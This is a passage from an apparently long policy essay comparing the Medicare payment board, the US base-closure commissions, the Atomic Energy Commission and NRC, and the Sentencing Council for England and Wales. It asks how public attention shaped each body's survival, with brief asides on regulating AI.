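Drug companies and doctors had their own reason to oppose the board, since it could cut what they earned, and they would surely have lobbied against it without Palin's talk of death panels. The drug industry's trade association announced its opposition when Congress passed the law, and KFF (2011), a health policy research organisation, lists repeal bills in both chambers from the same Congress that had created the board. But Palin's phrase let legislators who sided with drug companies and doctors say that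 they were protecting the elderly. Democrats began to make a similar argument, and Maloy's *The Hill Rehabs Palin's “Death Panels”* quotes a newspaper report of growing opposition from Democrats who said the board would harm people on Medicare.

No president ever nominated anyone to the board. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to Medicare spending, which never grew fast enough to require the board to act. Growth came close in 2016, when it was projected at 2.21 per cent against a target of 2.33. This cannot be the whole explanation, because presidents could fill seats before the trigger was met, and the law also told the board to recommend ways of restraining private health costs. President Obama had other reasons to leave the board empty. Each nominee would have needed Senate confirmation, probably after hearings about death panels, and would have given up other work for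 a board with little to do. An empty board also did not put the savings at risk, because the health secretary would write any cuts in its place. Cost and Herzberg, in *Failure to Launch*, blame the stalemate on the board's poor design and add that congressional Republicans slashed its funding.

Opponents had less success in court. A physician sued, arguing that Congress had handed over too much of its lawmaking power. A federal appeals court dismissed the case as premature because the harm he feared was "wholly contingent upon the occurrence of unforeseeable events", and in March 2015 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Congress, which could act before any harm occurred, repealed the board in February 2018 as part of a large budget act, which the Senate passed 71 to 28. Because the act covered so much else, the vote is a poor measure of senators' views on the board. *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018),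 published by the managed-care journal AJMC, reported that medical groups almost universally opposed the board.

### Closures that went ahead

Meanwhile, the base commissions had made hundreds of unpopular decisions. The Department of Defense's *Base Realignment and Closure* lists rounds in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) counts 424 bases, or parts of bases, marked for closure or realignment in those rounds. Each round reduced the military's facilities by about 5 per cent on average, measured by replacement cost. California alone lost the Presidio of San Francisco in the first round, Fort Ord in the second and the Mare Island naval shipyard in the third. People nearby could see what had closed and who had decided it, yet Congress let all five lists take effect.

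The amount of money saved is much less certain. The Defense Department claims savings of $12 billion a year. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the estimates were unlikely to remain valid, and the department admitted that it lacked complete records of how it had calculated them. By fiscal year 2020 the department had spent $64.5 billion on the five rounds, about 50 percent more than the commissions had expected, partly because it had to clean up polluted land. Congress is still paying for closed bases. It authorised about $460 million for them for fiscal year 2026, $50 million more than the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026).

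The 2005 round did the most to damage the method's reputation in Congress. Earlier rounds took place as the armed forces shrank at the end of the Cold War, and members could present them as a way to save money. In 2005 the country was at war, and the department used the round to reorganise its forces. The cost of carrying it out rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because of new construction. The commission called the department's forecast of savings "vastly overestimated". A Pentagon official later conceded that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the costs and that his department had deliberately used the round to pay for new facilities. The insulation that kept members from saving their own bases had therefore also weakened their control over spending, which gave them a respectable reason to refuse another round.

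Congress has refused to authorize a new round ever since. The department asked for one in each of its annual budget requests for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, under both President Obama and President Trump, and Congress turned down every request. Congress often added a clause to the annual defense laws banning spending on a new round, and did so for 2019 even though the department had not asked for one. The department argued that around a fifth of its facilities were surplus, but GAO found its method too inaccurate to support a reasonable estimate. The department's more recent studies give no overall figure, and the Navy has reported that it has too little space. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* provides money for past closures but no new round.

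In 2018 Congress tried a voluntary alternative, under which a governor could propose closing a base in his or her own state, with local support and without a commission. By April 2019 no state had asked. The response was very different in autumn 2026, when the Pentagon invited governors to bid for what Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’* (2026) described as the first newly built domestic base since the 1980s. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Eyeing 'Chunks' Of State And Federal Land For Proposed Military Base* (2026), Wyoming's military chief told legislators that the state had formed a task force and was looking at several sites, and that the Pentagon hoped to avoid going to Congress with "a big bill".

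### Why one list passed and the other never existed

The most obvious difference between the schemes is where the losses fell. A base closure badly hurts a few towns and leaves most congressional districts alone. Medicare pays doctors and hospitals in every district and covers tens of millions of people, nearly all of whom can vote. A member of Congress could therefore safely ignore a base closure elsewhere, but not a cut in Medicare.

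This explanation is incomplete, because a few people with a lot to lose often beat a majority with little at stake. Before 1988, for example, the representatives of towns around military bases generally won. The package vote stopped them from trading favours. Congress's treatment of military hospitals shows what happens without it. In 2020 the Defense Department announced plans to consolidate or downsize 48 medical facilities, with no independent commission and no single vote. Military Times' *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee proposed blocking changes at 41 facilities and restoring the staff and services they had already lost. Keeping its plans quiet had not protected the department, and members complained that it had told them too little about what it planned to close.

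The package vote works only after the list is public, because before that any member's base might be on it. In May 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*, the House voted 259 to 162 to delay the coming round until 2007. A year later the department named its bases, and Congress let the round go ahead. The difference between a possible list and a published one helps to explain why Congress never rejected a list but has since refused to authorise new ones.

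The payment board never got past the earlier stage. Since it never proposed cuts, every doctor, hospital, drug company and patient could imagine being its target. A proposal would have identified the losers, who might have been a fairly small group, and reassured everyone else. It might also have made the death-panel story harder to believe, because journalists could have pointed to a dull list of fee changes. This is speculation, since a proposal to cut fees could also have frightened patients. McDonough, who defended the board in the *Milbank Quarterly*, thought people tend to want cost control in general but dislike it once they see the details.

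A second explanation is that the commissions were temporary. A threatened town had roughly six months to organise between the department's list and the congressional deadline, and by the time its residents' anger had affected any votes, the commission no longer existed. The board's opponents had eight years, and could introduce a new repeal bill in every Congress. But a temporary body ends if Congress does nothing, and its supporters need a new law to bring it back, whereas ending a permanent body normally takes a new law. This legal advantage does seem to have delayed the payment board's repeal, but because nobody had appointed any members, the delay preserved only the board's legal provision. The commissions benefited more from being able to finish their work before they lost political support.

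The third difference is party support. Both parties helped create the base commissions, and the president chose their members in consultation with congressional leaders. The law that created the payment board passed without Republican votes. Democrats held the White House and both chambers in 2010, and Republicans held all three in February 2018, the change Lewis found most dangerous for an agency. Yet most of the health law survived that Republican government, and by then many Democrats had also turned against the board. Bipartisan support has not revived the base commissions either. When the Trump administration requested a new round in 2017, a prominent Republican opposed it and a prominent Democrat backed it (Gould 2017, *Inhofe*). Members' views of closures seem to depend more on their districts than on their parties.

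Two schemes that differ in at least three ways are too few to show exactly how much each difference mattered. Costs and party support probably explain why the board had so many enemies. The package vote and the short life of each commission better explain why the enemies of base closures, who were just as determined, kept losing. A regulator that ruled on one AI model at a time would have no list of decisions to put to a single vote.

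The original claim is right that an agency can collapse once the public learns to fear it, but that fear need not come from anything the agency has done. Opponents of the payment board drew public attention to it by describing decisions it might make, including some that its own statute prohibited. Keeping its early decisions technical and uncontroversial would not have helped, because the attack began before it could make any. The base commissions' decisions were painful and public, but they stood because the people they hurt could not assemble a majority within 45 days.

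## The Atomic Energy Commission: from secrecy to public quarrel

Unlike the payment board, which never made a decision, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) operated for almost thirty years, running the American nuclear weapons programme and deciding where companies could build reactors. Congress created it in 1946 and voted to split it up in 1974. In its early years it was secretive and faced little public criticism, but by the end its safety decisions were front-page news. Public attention is not the only possible explanation for its abolition, because the AEC also had a conflict of interest built into its job and Congress acted during an energy crisis.

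### Three jobs and one committee

The 1946 law created a virtual government monopoly on nuclear technology, run by five commissioners. Most of Congress had little say in their decisions. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled every bill on civilian or military nuclear power. It had nine members from each chamber, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Joint Committees* (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to write legislation.

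In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies, mostly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop nuclear power first. A government that copied the nuclear model for AI might feel similar pressure. The AEC now had to make weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that a single agency could not reconcile these jobs. They were staff historians at the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the AEC's failings.

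The Joint Committee was friendly in that it wanted more reactors sooner. It often fought with the AEC, but mainly because its Democratic majority thought the government should build more of them itself. In 1956 two of its members proposed a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants, which failed narrowly. Overseers who complain mostly about delay give a regulator a strong reason to approve projects quickly.

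A dispute that year showed how the AEC handled doubts about safety. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison had applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, privately told the commissioners that it did not know enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, mentioned while defending his budget in Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking, although his staff had not finished reviewing the application. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's doubts.

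The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. It offered the Joint Committee a copy on the condition that the committee keep it confidential, and the committee rejected the condition. On 2 August the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one.

The Joint Committee's staff then considered whether a separate agency should regulate reactors, but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, a 1957 law required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licensing cases and to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these requirements but accepted them because they came in a bill that gave reactor owners government-backed accident insurance.

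### From bomb tests to reactor sites

Until the mid-1950s, debate over safe doses of radiation was mostly confined to scientists. Then American, Soviet and British bomb tests spread radioactive fallout over populated areas far from the test sites. Scientists disagreed sharply and publicly about how dangerous it was, and by the end of the decade fallout had become an issue in political campaigns and congressional hearings. The AEC tightened its radiation limits, effective January 1961, although the expert bodies whose advice it followed saw no evidence that the old limits had been dangerous.

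The worry soon spread to civilian work. The AEC had allowed low-level radioactive waste to be dumped in the ocean for more than a decade, but this became controversial only after the fallout dispute. In 1963 and 1964, protesters helped stop two proposed reactors, Ravenswood in New York City and Bodega Bay near California's San Andreas fault. The officials who reviewed these sites had no control over bomb tests, but they worked for the agency that ran them. A regulator can therefore lose its obscurity because of what others in the same agency do.

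Utilities also bought more reactors each year: 4 in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new ones were far larger than any then running. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. Utilities complained about delays, and more communities learned that they might soon have a reactor nearby.

In 1969 the AEC faced two public disputes. Reactors released warm water into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish, and the AEC said it could legally regulate only radiation. Courts agreed, but *Sports Illustrated* accused the agency of protecting power companies. Then John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, estimated that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most radiation specialists sided with the AEC, which answered that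 the whole population could not receive a dose calculated for someone standing at a plant's boundary. Even so, in June 1971 it proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

The courts were less sympathetic to the AEC over a new environmental law, which took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental questions at a licensing hearing only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs reactor in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

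James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight their political battles. This was a sharp change of policy, but by then people were also arguing about whether reactors could melt down.

### The cooling tests

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to get new water to the core before it melts. Engineers had long assumed that if the pumps failed, the containment building around the reactor would hold in the radioactive material. The outside safety panel questioned this assumption for the larger new reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a molten core could breach the building. Public safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which engineers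 had barely tested. The AEC nevertheless moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the fast breeder, its main development project.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally ran small tests. They heated a simulated core, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The simulated core was only 9 inches long, against 144 inches for a real one, and the setup differed from a power reactor in other ways, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict real accidents.

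The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even withheld them from the Joint Committee. According to Walker and Wellock, it did so because utilities were demanding faster licences, opponents were contesting several new reactors, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the agency published interim rules for emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter quietly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

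To avoid having the same argument at every licensing hearing, the AEC held one long hearing on the rules. It began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The testimony showed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the value of the rules. The hearing served its technical purpose, since the final rules included a few small but important changes. But the AEC had been asking the public to trust its engineers' judgement, and newspaper readers now knew that the engineers were divided.

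### Why secrecy is different from low salience

Obscurity and secrecy can seem the same from inside an agency, since nobody complains in either case. They differ once people take an interest, because outsiders can look up an obscure decision but not a secret one.

People who suddenly take an interest in an obscure but public decision can criticise the record, but they can't easily claim that officials hid it. Secrecy only postpones attention, and when a secret comes out, officials have to defend both the decision and the concealment. The AEC had a reasonable case that the Idaho tests were crude and that its safety margins were generous, but it had no good answer for why it had not told a committee that supported it.

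Secrecy also alienates allies. In 1956 and again in 1971, the AEC withheld information from the Joint Committee, whose members could have defended the agency to the rest of Congress. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because everyone who knows must stay quiet. In 1956, Murray, an AEC commissioner, told Congress about the panel's doubts.

Some of the AEC's secrecy was unavoidable, because the agency made nuclear weapons. But the safety panel's report and the Idaho tests both concerned civilian power plants, and the reasons for withholding the findings had little to do with defence. The AEC seems to have carried the weapons programme's habits of secrecy into civilian work that did not need them.

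Openness would not have spared the AEC from controversy. Its radiation limits and its position on warm water were public, and both hurt its reputation. The dispute over warm water died out after most utilities on inland waterways agreed to build cooling towers or ponds and Congress gave the AEC authority over the problem. The dispute over emergency cooling was still making headlines when Congress considered splitting the agency. The AEC's concealment probably helped keep that dispute in the news, although a reactor meltdown is also much more frightening than warm water in a river.

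### Why Congress split the commission

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Two new agencies replaced the AEC on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over its development work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The AEC's end was much milder than the payment board's because all of its functions continued.

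Critics mainly argued that the AEC had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and one compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. The conflict was real, as the Detroit permit and the money taken from safety research show. But the AEC had had both jobs since 1954, and Congress had looked at the conflict in 1956 and left it in place, so the conflict cannot explain why Congress acted in 1974 and not earlier. By 1974, many more people knew about it, and they saw each new dispute as further proof that the AEC put the industry first. Public attention and the conflict of interest probably did more damage together than either would have done alone.

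The energy crisis explains the timing better. After Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could focus on licensing reactors, presumably to license them faster. The report on the Senate's version of the bill (U.S. Congress, 1974) lists combining scattered energy research ahead of improving nuclear regulation. Nixon had also been trying to regroup federal departments since 1971, and in June 1973, before the embargo, he proposed moving the AEC's research into a new energy agency and leaving licensing to a separate body. Some kind of split might therefore have happened even if the public had never heard of the Idaho tests.

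The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) names Chet Holifield as the bill's sponsor. Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, supported nuclear power and was one of the two who had proposed the six government reactors in 1956. A separate licensing agency appealed both to industry, which wanted quicker decisions, and to critics, who wanted a regulator that did not also promote nuclear power. Party politics, so important in Lewis's data, explains little here, since a Republican president signed a Democrat's bill.

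The most likely explanation is that public attention destroyed the AEC's credibility and made its supporters willing to see it abolished, while the energy crisis and Nixon's plans determined when that happened and what replaced it. Wider distrust of government, which Walker and Wellock link largely to the Vietnam War, also hurt the AEC. That distrust would have hurt any federal agency in the news, so the effect of the AEC's own mistakes is harder to isolate.

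The Joint Committee outlived the AEC by only two years. In January 1977 the House used its own rules to strip the committee of its power over legislation, much as it later suspended the payment board's procedures. A law approved on 20 September abolished the committee and passed its responsibilities to others (U.S. Congress, 1977), so nuclear regulation lost the small group of legislators who had kept it away from everyone else.

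### The NRC after Three Mile Island

The NRC's position was simpler than the AEC's because Congress had told it only to regulate. The NRC (2014) credits the separation of regulation from promotion with making oversight of the industry credible. But the new agency began badly. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle started a fire at a reactor in Alabama, which burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one unit's safety equipment. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a major study that had found the risk from reactors to be very small.

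Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling system started, but the operators misread the situation and reduced its flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But the NRC's chairman worried for several days that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 people left their homes. In one poll, opponents of building new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time.

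Visibility and harm are not enough on their own to end an agency. The NRC, unlike the AEC, survived them and took on more work. It put at least two inspectors at every plant, toughened operator training and, after prodding from Congress, required evacuation plans for the surrounding area. It stopped issuing operating licences for a time, then granted one in August 1980 and more than 40 others over the next nine years, some of them after long public fights. According to the Department of Energy's summary of Wellock and Boyle's history, the NRC also survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

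One likely reason is that an accident makes a safety regulator seem more necessary, at least if the regulator had no stake in the industry's growth. People could more easily accuse the NRC of incompetence than of promoting reactors. Utilities also needed a regulator the public trusted, because a licence from a distrusted one was worth less to them. Luck may also have helped, since utilities ordered no new plants in the years after 1978, so the NRC had no new sites to choose and fewer communities to upset.

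### Pressure from the other side

The biggest challenge to the NRC's independence came in 2025, and no accident or public outcry prompted it. On 23 May President Trump signed an executive order to reform the agency. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on licence renewals, and restricts the fees it can recover if it is late. The order also requires the agency to revise all its regulations.

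In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. By law the president can remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removals has since left that protection with little force. Hanson's dismissal looks more like the FTC dismissals than the backlash against the AEC. The AEC lost public trust because people thought it approved reactors too easily, whereas the president and the nuclear industry's supporters thought the NRC approved them too slowly.

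Many members of Congress agreed with them. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act had already directed the NRC to work more efficiently. In May 2026 Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the NRC, praised two commissioners, one of them a Democrat, for rewriting the agency's mission statement. Her remarks in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* (2026) linked the new statement to the need to "preserve and rapidly expand nuclear capacity". The NRC still doesn't sell reactors, but its leaders now describe success partly as getting them built. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, chairman since January 2026, defined success as "shovels in the ground", although he also stressed safety and called the NRC an independent regulator.

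By spring 2026 the NRC again had all five commissioners. Its proposed 2027 budget is nearly $80 million lower than the previous year's, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports a plan to cut nearly 200 full-time jobs. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". He also warned that it was meeting its deadlines only because it was reviewing roughly one application at a time.

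None of this proves that reactors have become less safe. The NRC says it still reviews every application independently, and it recently renewed one reactor's licence in nearly half the usual time. It has also given way to some objections. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that new rules on contested licensing hearings, published in November 2026, impose strict deadlines but leave out a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers. The NRC has kept its existence and its statute but lost a commissioner and some freedom to decide how long a safety review should take.

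The changes also affect the outside safety panel whose report the AEC withheld in 1956 and which later pressed the AEC to study core meltdowns. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule published on 17 November 2026 limits the panel to reviews that the NRC thinks the law requires. The panel will no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. The NRC used a fast procedure meant for changes it considers uncontroversial, and the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections within a month.

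## The Sentencing Council for England and Wales: a quiet body overruled in months

The Atomic Energy Commission hid its most awkward findings, but the Sentencing Council for England and Wales published its disputed wording in draft in November 2023. It invited comments for twelve weeks and received few complaints. In March 2025 an opposition politician attacked the final version in Parliament. The Council suspended the guideline within four weeks, and a new law overruled it within four months. The wording had changed much less than the attention it received, so the case is close to a before-and-after test of whether attention endangers an independent body.

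### Fifteen quiet years

Parliament created the Council in 2009, and it began work in 2010. It writes the guidelines that judges and magistrates use to decide sentences. Courts must follow these guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The guidelines cover hundreds of offences, including kidnap and hare coursing.

*Imposition guideline* (Davis, 2025), a public letter from the appeal judge who then chaired the Council, describes its membership. Eight of the 14 members are judges or magistrates. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, appoints them with the agreement of the Lord Chancellor, the cabinet minister for justice. The Lord Chancellor appoints the other six, who include a police chief, a defence lawyer and someone to represent victims, with the Lady Chief Justice's agreement. The Lord Chancellor could send a representative to meetings, comment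 on every draft and propose changes to a guideline. But the Council only had to consider such proposals, and no minister could stop it from issuing a guideline.

Ministers seem to have been content with this. Roberts says in *The politicisation of sentencing guidance in England & Wales* that neither governments nor opposition politicians had previously interfered with the Council or put pressure on it. As a former member he is hardly neutral, but the press coverage suggests the Council did little that politicians would want to interfere with. The Sentencing Council's *Annual report 2024/25* (2025) notes that the *New Law Journal* and the *Liverpool Echo* covered its first guidelines on blackmail, kidnap and false imprisonment. A consultation on new motoring guidelines drew 68 responses, and one on the extra orders that courts can attach to a sentence drew 45.

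The Council didn't want to be obscure. In July 2024 it launched a website where people could watch short films of sentencing hearings and compare their own decisions with the judge's, partly to challenge the belief that courts are too lenient. Many people had opinions about sentencing, but few followed how the Council wrote its guidelines.

### One line in a list

A *pre-sentence report* is an assessment of an offender, usually by a probation officer, that a court reads before passing sentence. The law requires courts to get one unless they think it unnecessary. The Council had evidence that courts were skipping reports they needed. Members who sat in the Court of Appeal had seen cases in which courts had sent pregnant women and sole carers of young children to prison without a report.

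The Council therefore added a list of groups when it revised its guideline on community and custodial sentences, known as the Imposition guideline. Courts use it for offenders on the borderline of prison terms of up to two years, and the Council thinks it is probably the guideline they consult most. The draft said that a report "may be particularly important" for people in the listed groups, which included offenders from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

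About 150 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Davis counts 17 who objected to the list or to one of its groups, and eight who mentioned the line about minorities, four of them magistrates. The sentencing minister in the then Conservative government welcomed the fuller guidance. The House of Commons Justice Committee asked the Council to make clear that offenders outside the list could also need a report. As far as the Council's press office knew, newspapers commented only on what the draft said about women.

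The Council then strengthened the wording, so that the final version said a report "will normally be considered necessary" for the listed groups. Davis explains that this matched the language of the statute and that "normally" left judges their discretion. But it reads as a firmer instruction, and the public consultation had covered only the milder version. Labour had won power in July 2024, after the consultation closed, so the new government had never formally commented on either version.

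### Twenty-six days in March

On Monday 3 March 2025, Council staff went through the final text with Ministry of Justice officials. According to Davis, none of the officials raised concerns about the line about minorities. The Council published the guideline two days later, to take effect on 1 April.

On the day of publication, Robert Jenrick, the Conservative shadow justice secretary, told the House of Commons that the guideline would make prison less likely for minorities. He called it a "two-tier approach to sentencing" and asked why the Justice Secretary was "enshrining this double standard". Davis replied that afternoon that reports give courts information and do not indicate a sentence.

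On 6 March the Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, wrote to Davis. Mountford Chambers, a set of barristers, quotes her as saying that she would consider whether the Council should make "policy decisions of such import". Davis rejected her objection on 10 March. He argued that the state, which prosecutes offenders, should not also decide their sentences, and that ministers would breach this principle if they dictated guidelines. The two met on 13 March. On 17 March Jenrick told the Commons that the rules would infect the justice system with "the virus of identity politics".

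In a letter of 20 March, *The Imposition of Community and Custodial Sentences Guideline*, Mahmood (2025) asked the Council to delete the whole list, or at least to consult again. The Council held a special meeting on 25 March and refused both requests two days later. New Law Journal reports that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had also urged the Council to drop the guideline. Over the following weekend, he and Mahmood said they were considering emergency legislation, according to The Spectator Australia (2025).

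On the morning of Monday 31 March, Mahmood told Davis that she was about to introduce a bill making the list unlawful. By that evening the Council had postponed the guideline, a few hours before it was due to take effect. In its *Statement on the revised Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline* (2025), the Council maintained that the text was "necessary and appropriate" and that it had chosen to wait. The Spectator Australia's description of this as a "humiliating climbdown" is harsh but fairly accurate.

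### The Act

Mahmood introduced the bill on 1 April, and it became law on 19 June, 106 days after the Council published the guideline. The Commons debated it on 22 April and passed it on 30 April (Westminster Brief, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025*, 2025). None of the 18 amendments at the committee stage in the House of Lords or the nine at the report stage succeeded (Parallel Parliament, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025*, 2025).

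Under the main provision of UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025), guidelines on these reports "may not include provision framed by reference to different personal characteristics of an offender". Personal characteristics include "in particular" race, religion or belief, and cultural background. The words "in particular" leave the list open, so a reader cannot easily tell which other characteristics it covers. In Hansard's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025), the Liberal Democrat Lord Beith calls the bill "an extremely unclear piece of legislation".

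The ban affected more than the disputed guideline. The Sentencing Council's *Amendments to guidelines as a result of the Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports)* (2025) announced that several existing guidelines would change from 16 June to comply with the new law. The amended Imposition guideline took effect on 1 September.

### Information or policy

*The Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline* (Davis, 2025), the letter of refusal, sets out the Council's reasons. A pre-sentence report informs the judge but does not fix the sentence. It can even count against the offender, for example if the probation officer finds that he does not understand the damage he did. The guideline did not oblige courts to order a report for anyone on the list or stop them ordering one for anyone else. For some offences, courts are more likely to send offenders from some ethnic minorities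 straight to prison than white offenders, for reasons nobody fully understands. Judges may know less about these offenders' backgrounds, so the Council thought more information would help them sentence more fairly.

Mahmood agreed that the disparity was real, but argued that because its causes were complex and unclear, politicians accountable to voters should deal with it. She thought that encouraging judges to order a report for one named group and not another was itself unequal treatment. She also wanted courts to use more reports for everyone, and promised the probation service more capacity. Jack Straw, the Labour minister who created the Council, supported her in a statement to the think tank Policy Exchange, published in its *Two Tier Justice*. But the Liberal Democrat Lord Marks told peers that he found her position "baffling", because the guideline did not recommend lighter sentences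 for anyone (Hansard, *Sentencing Council Guidelines*, 2025).

Lord Marks was right about the text, and Jenrick's claim that the guideline created separate sentencing rules was wrong. But Davis's two letters are not quite consistent. On 10 March he wrote that fuller information was one way to address the disparity, which was why ethnic minority offenders were on the list. On 27 March he wrote that the list was only ever about information and judges should not introduce policies to correct the imbalance. Giving judges more information can also reduce a disparity, but deciding to reduce a disparity between ethnic groups looks a lot like policy.

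Davis also cited appeals in which he thought a report would have changed the outcome. If reports can keep people out of prison, it matters who gets them, especially while probation officers have limited time. Mahmood therefore had a reasonable case that deciding who gets priority for reports was a political question, even though the popular version of the complaint was false.

### Was it attention or equal treatment?

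The same line was open to public comment in 2023 and caused no row, so the question of equal treatment was not enough on its own, and somebody had to draw attention to it. Attention was not enough either, since newspapers noticed what the draft said about women and no minister tried to overrule the Council over that. The list also singled out pregnant offenders and sole carers, but at the meeting on 13 March Mahmood objected only to the minorities line. The paragraph was probably vulnerable from the start because it treated ethnic and religious groups differently, and Jenrick's speech determined when the Council faced the consequences. Few of the Council's other guidelines could have caused a similar row, because most deal with how serious an offence is rather than who committed it.

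The comparison is not a clean experiment, because other things had also changed by 2025, including the government and the wording, and the guideline was about to take effect. But of these changes, only Jenrick's attack came in the two days between the ministry's silence on 3 March and the start of the row.

The Council followed its procedure carefully but had no warning of the objections. The Lord Chancellor's representative had attended every meeting on the guideline, and the Council had consulted everyone the law required. But it mostly heard from specialists and officials, few of whom saw a problem. In *The Spectator*, Shipley complained that Davis's first letter was "obsessed with procedure". This was a bit unfair, since Mahmood had raised the matter as if the Council had surprised her with it, but Davis did little in the letter to answer people who objected to the guideline's content.

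The Council's independence did not protect the minister from blame, either. Jenrick held Mahmood responsible for a decision that the Council had made and she had no power to change. Delegation shifts blame only if voters and opponents accept that somebody else made the choice. Otherwise, a minister takes the blame for the decisions of a body she cannot direct, which gives her a strong reason to overrule it.

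The Council also had no large party to defend it. Labour had created the Council and the Conservatives had welcomed the draft guideline, but in 2025 the two parties competed to oppose the guideline. This differs from the American pattern, in which agencies are most at risk when their founders' opponents take power.

### What the Council lost

The Council survived, although British governments often close bodies like it. Davis died on 7 June 2025, shortly before the Act became law. His deputy wrote in the annual report that critics had personally attacked him and other members over a decision the whole Council had made. Lady Justice May has chaired the Council since October 2025. In July 2026 it still had 14 members and was consulting on its objectives for 2027 to 2030.

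Under section 20 of the *Sentencing Act 2026* (2026), which took effect on 22 March 2026, the Council also needs the consent of both the Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice before it can issue a final guideline. Either can refuse only if they think it necessary to maintain public confidence in the criminal justice system, and they must give Parliament their reasons. Roberts adds that under section 19 the Lord Chancellor must also approve the Council's business plan, which sets out the guidelines it will work on each year. He considers this approval power as troubling as the veto.

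Roberts says the government took the consent rule from a bill Jenrick had proposed. Jenrick's clause, as Roberts quotes it, was harsher because it required only a minister's consent and gave no grounds for refusal. In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti suggested giving the Lord Chancellor's role to the Justice Committee, but the government did not adopt this. The Lady Chief Justice told *The Times* that the plan could lead judges to resign from the Council.

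Mahmood had already used this seemingly narrow ground for refusal in her letter of 20 March, when she warned that the guideline risked eroding public confidence. In 2025 she needed an Act of Parliament to stop the guideline, but a Lord Chancellor can now stop one by sending Parliament a statement of reasons.

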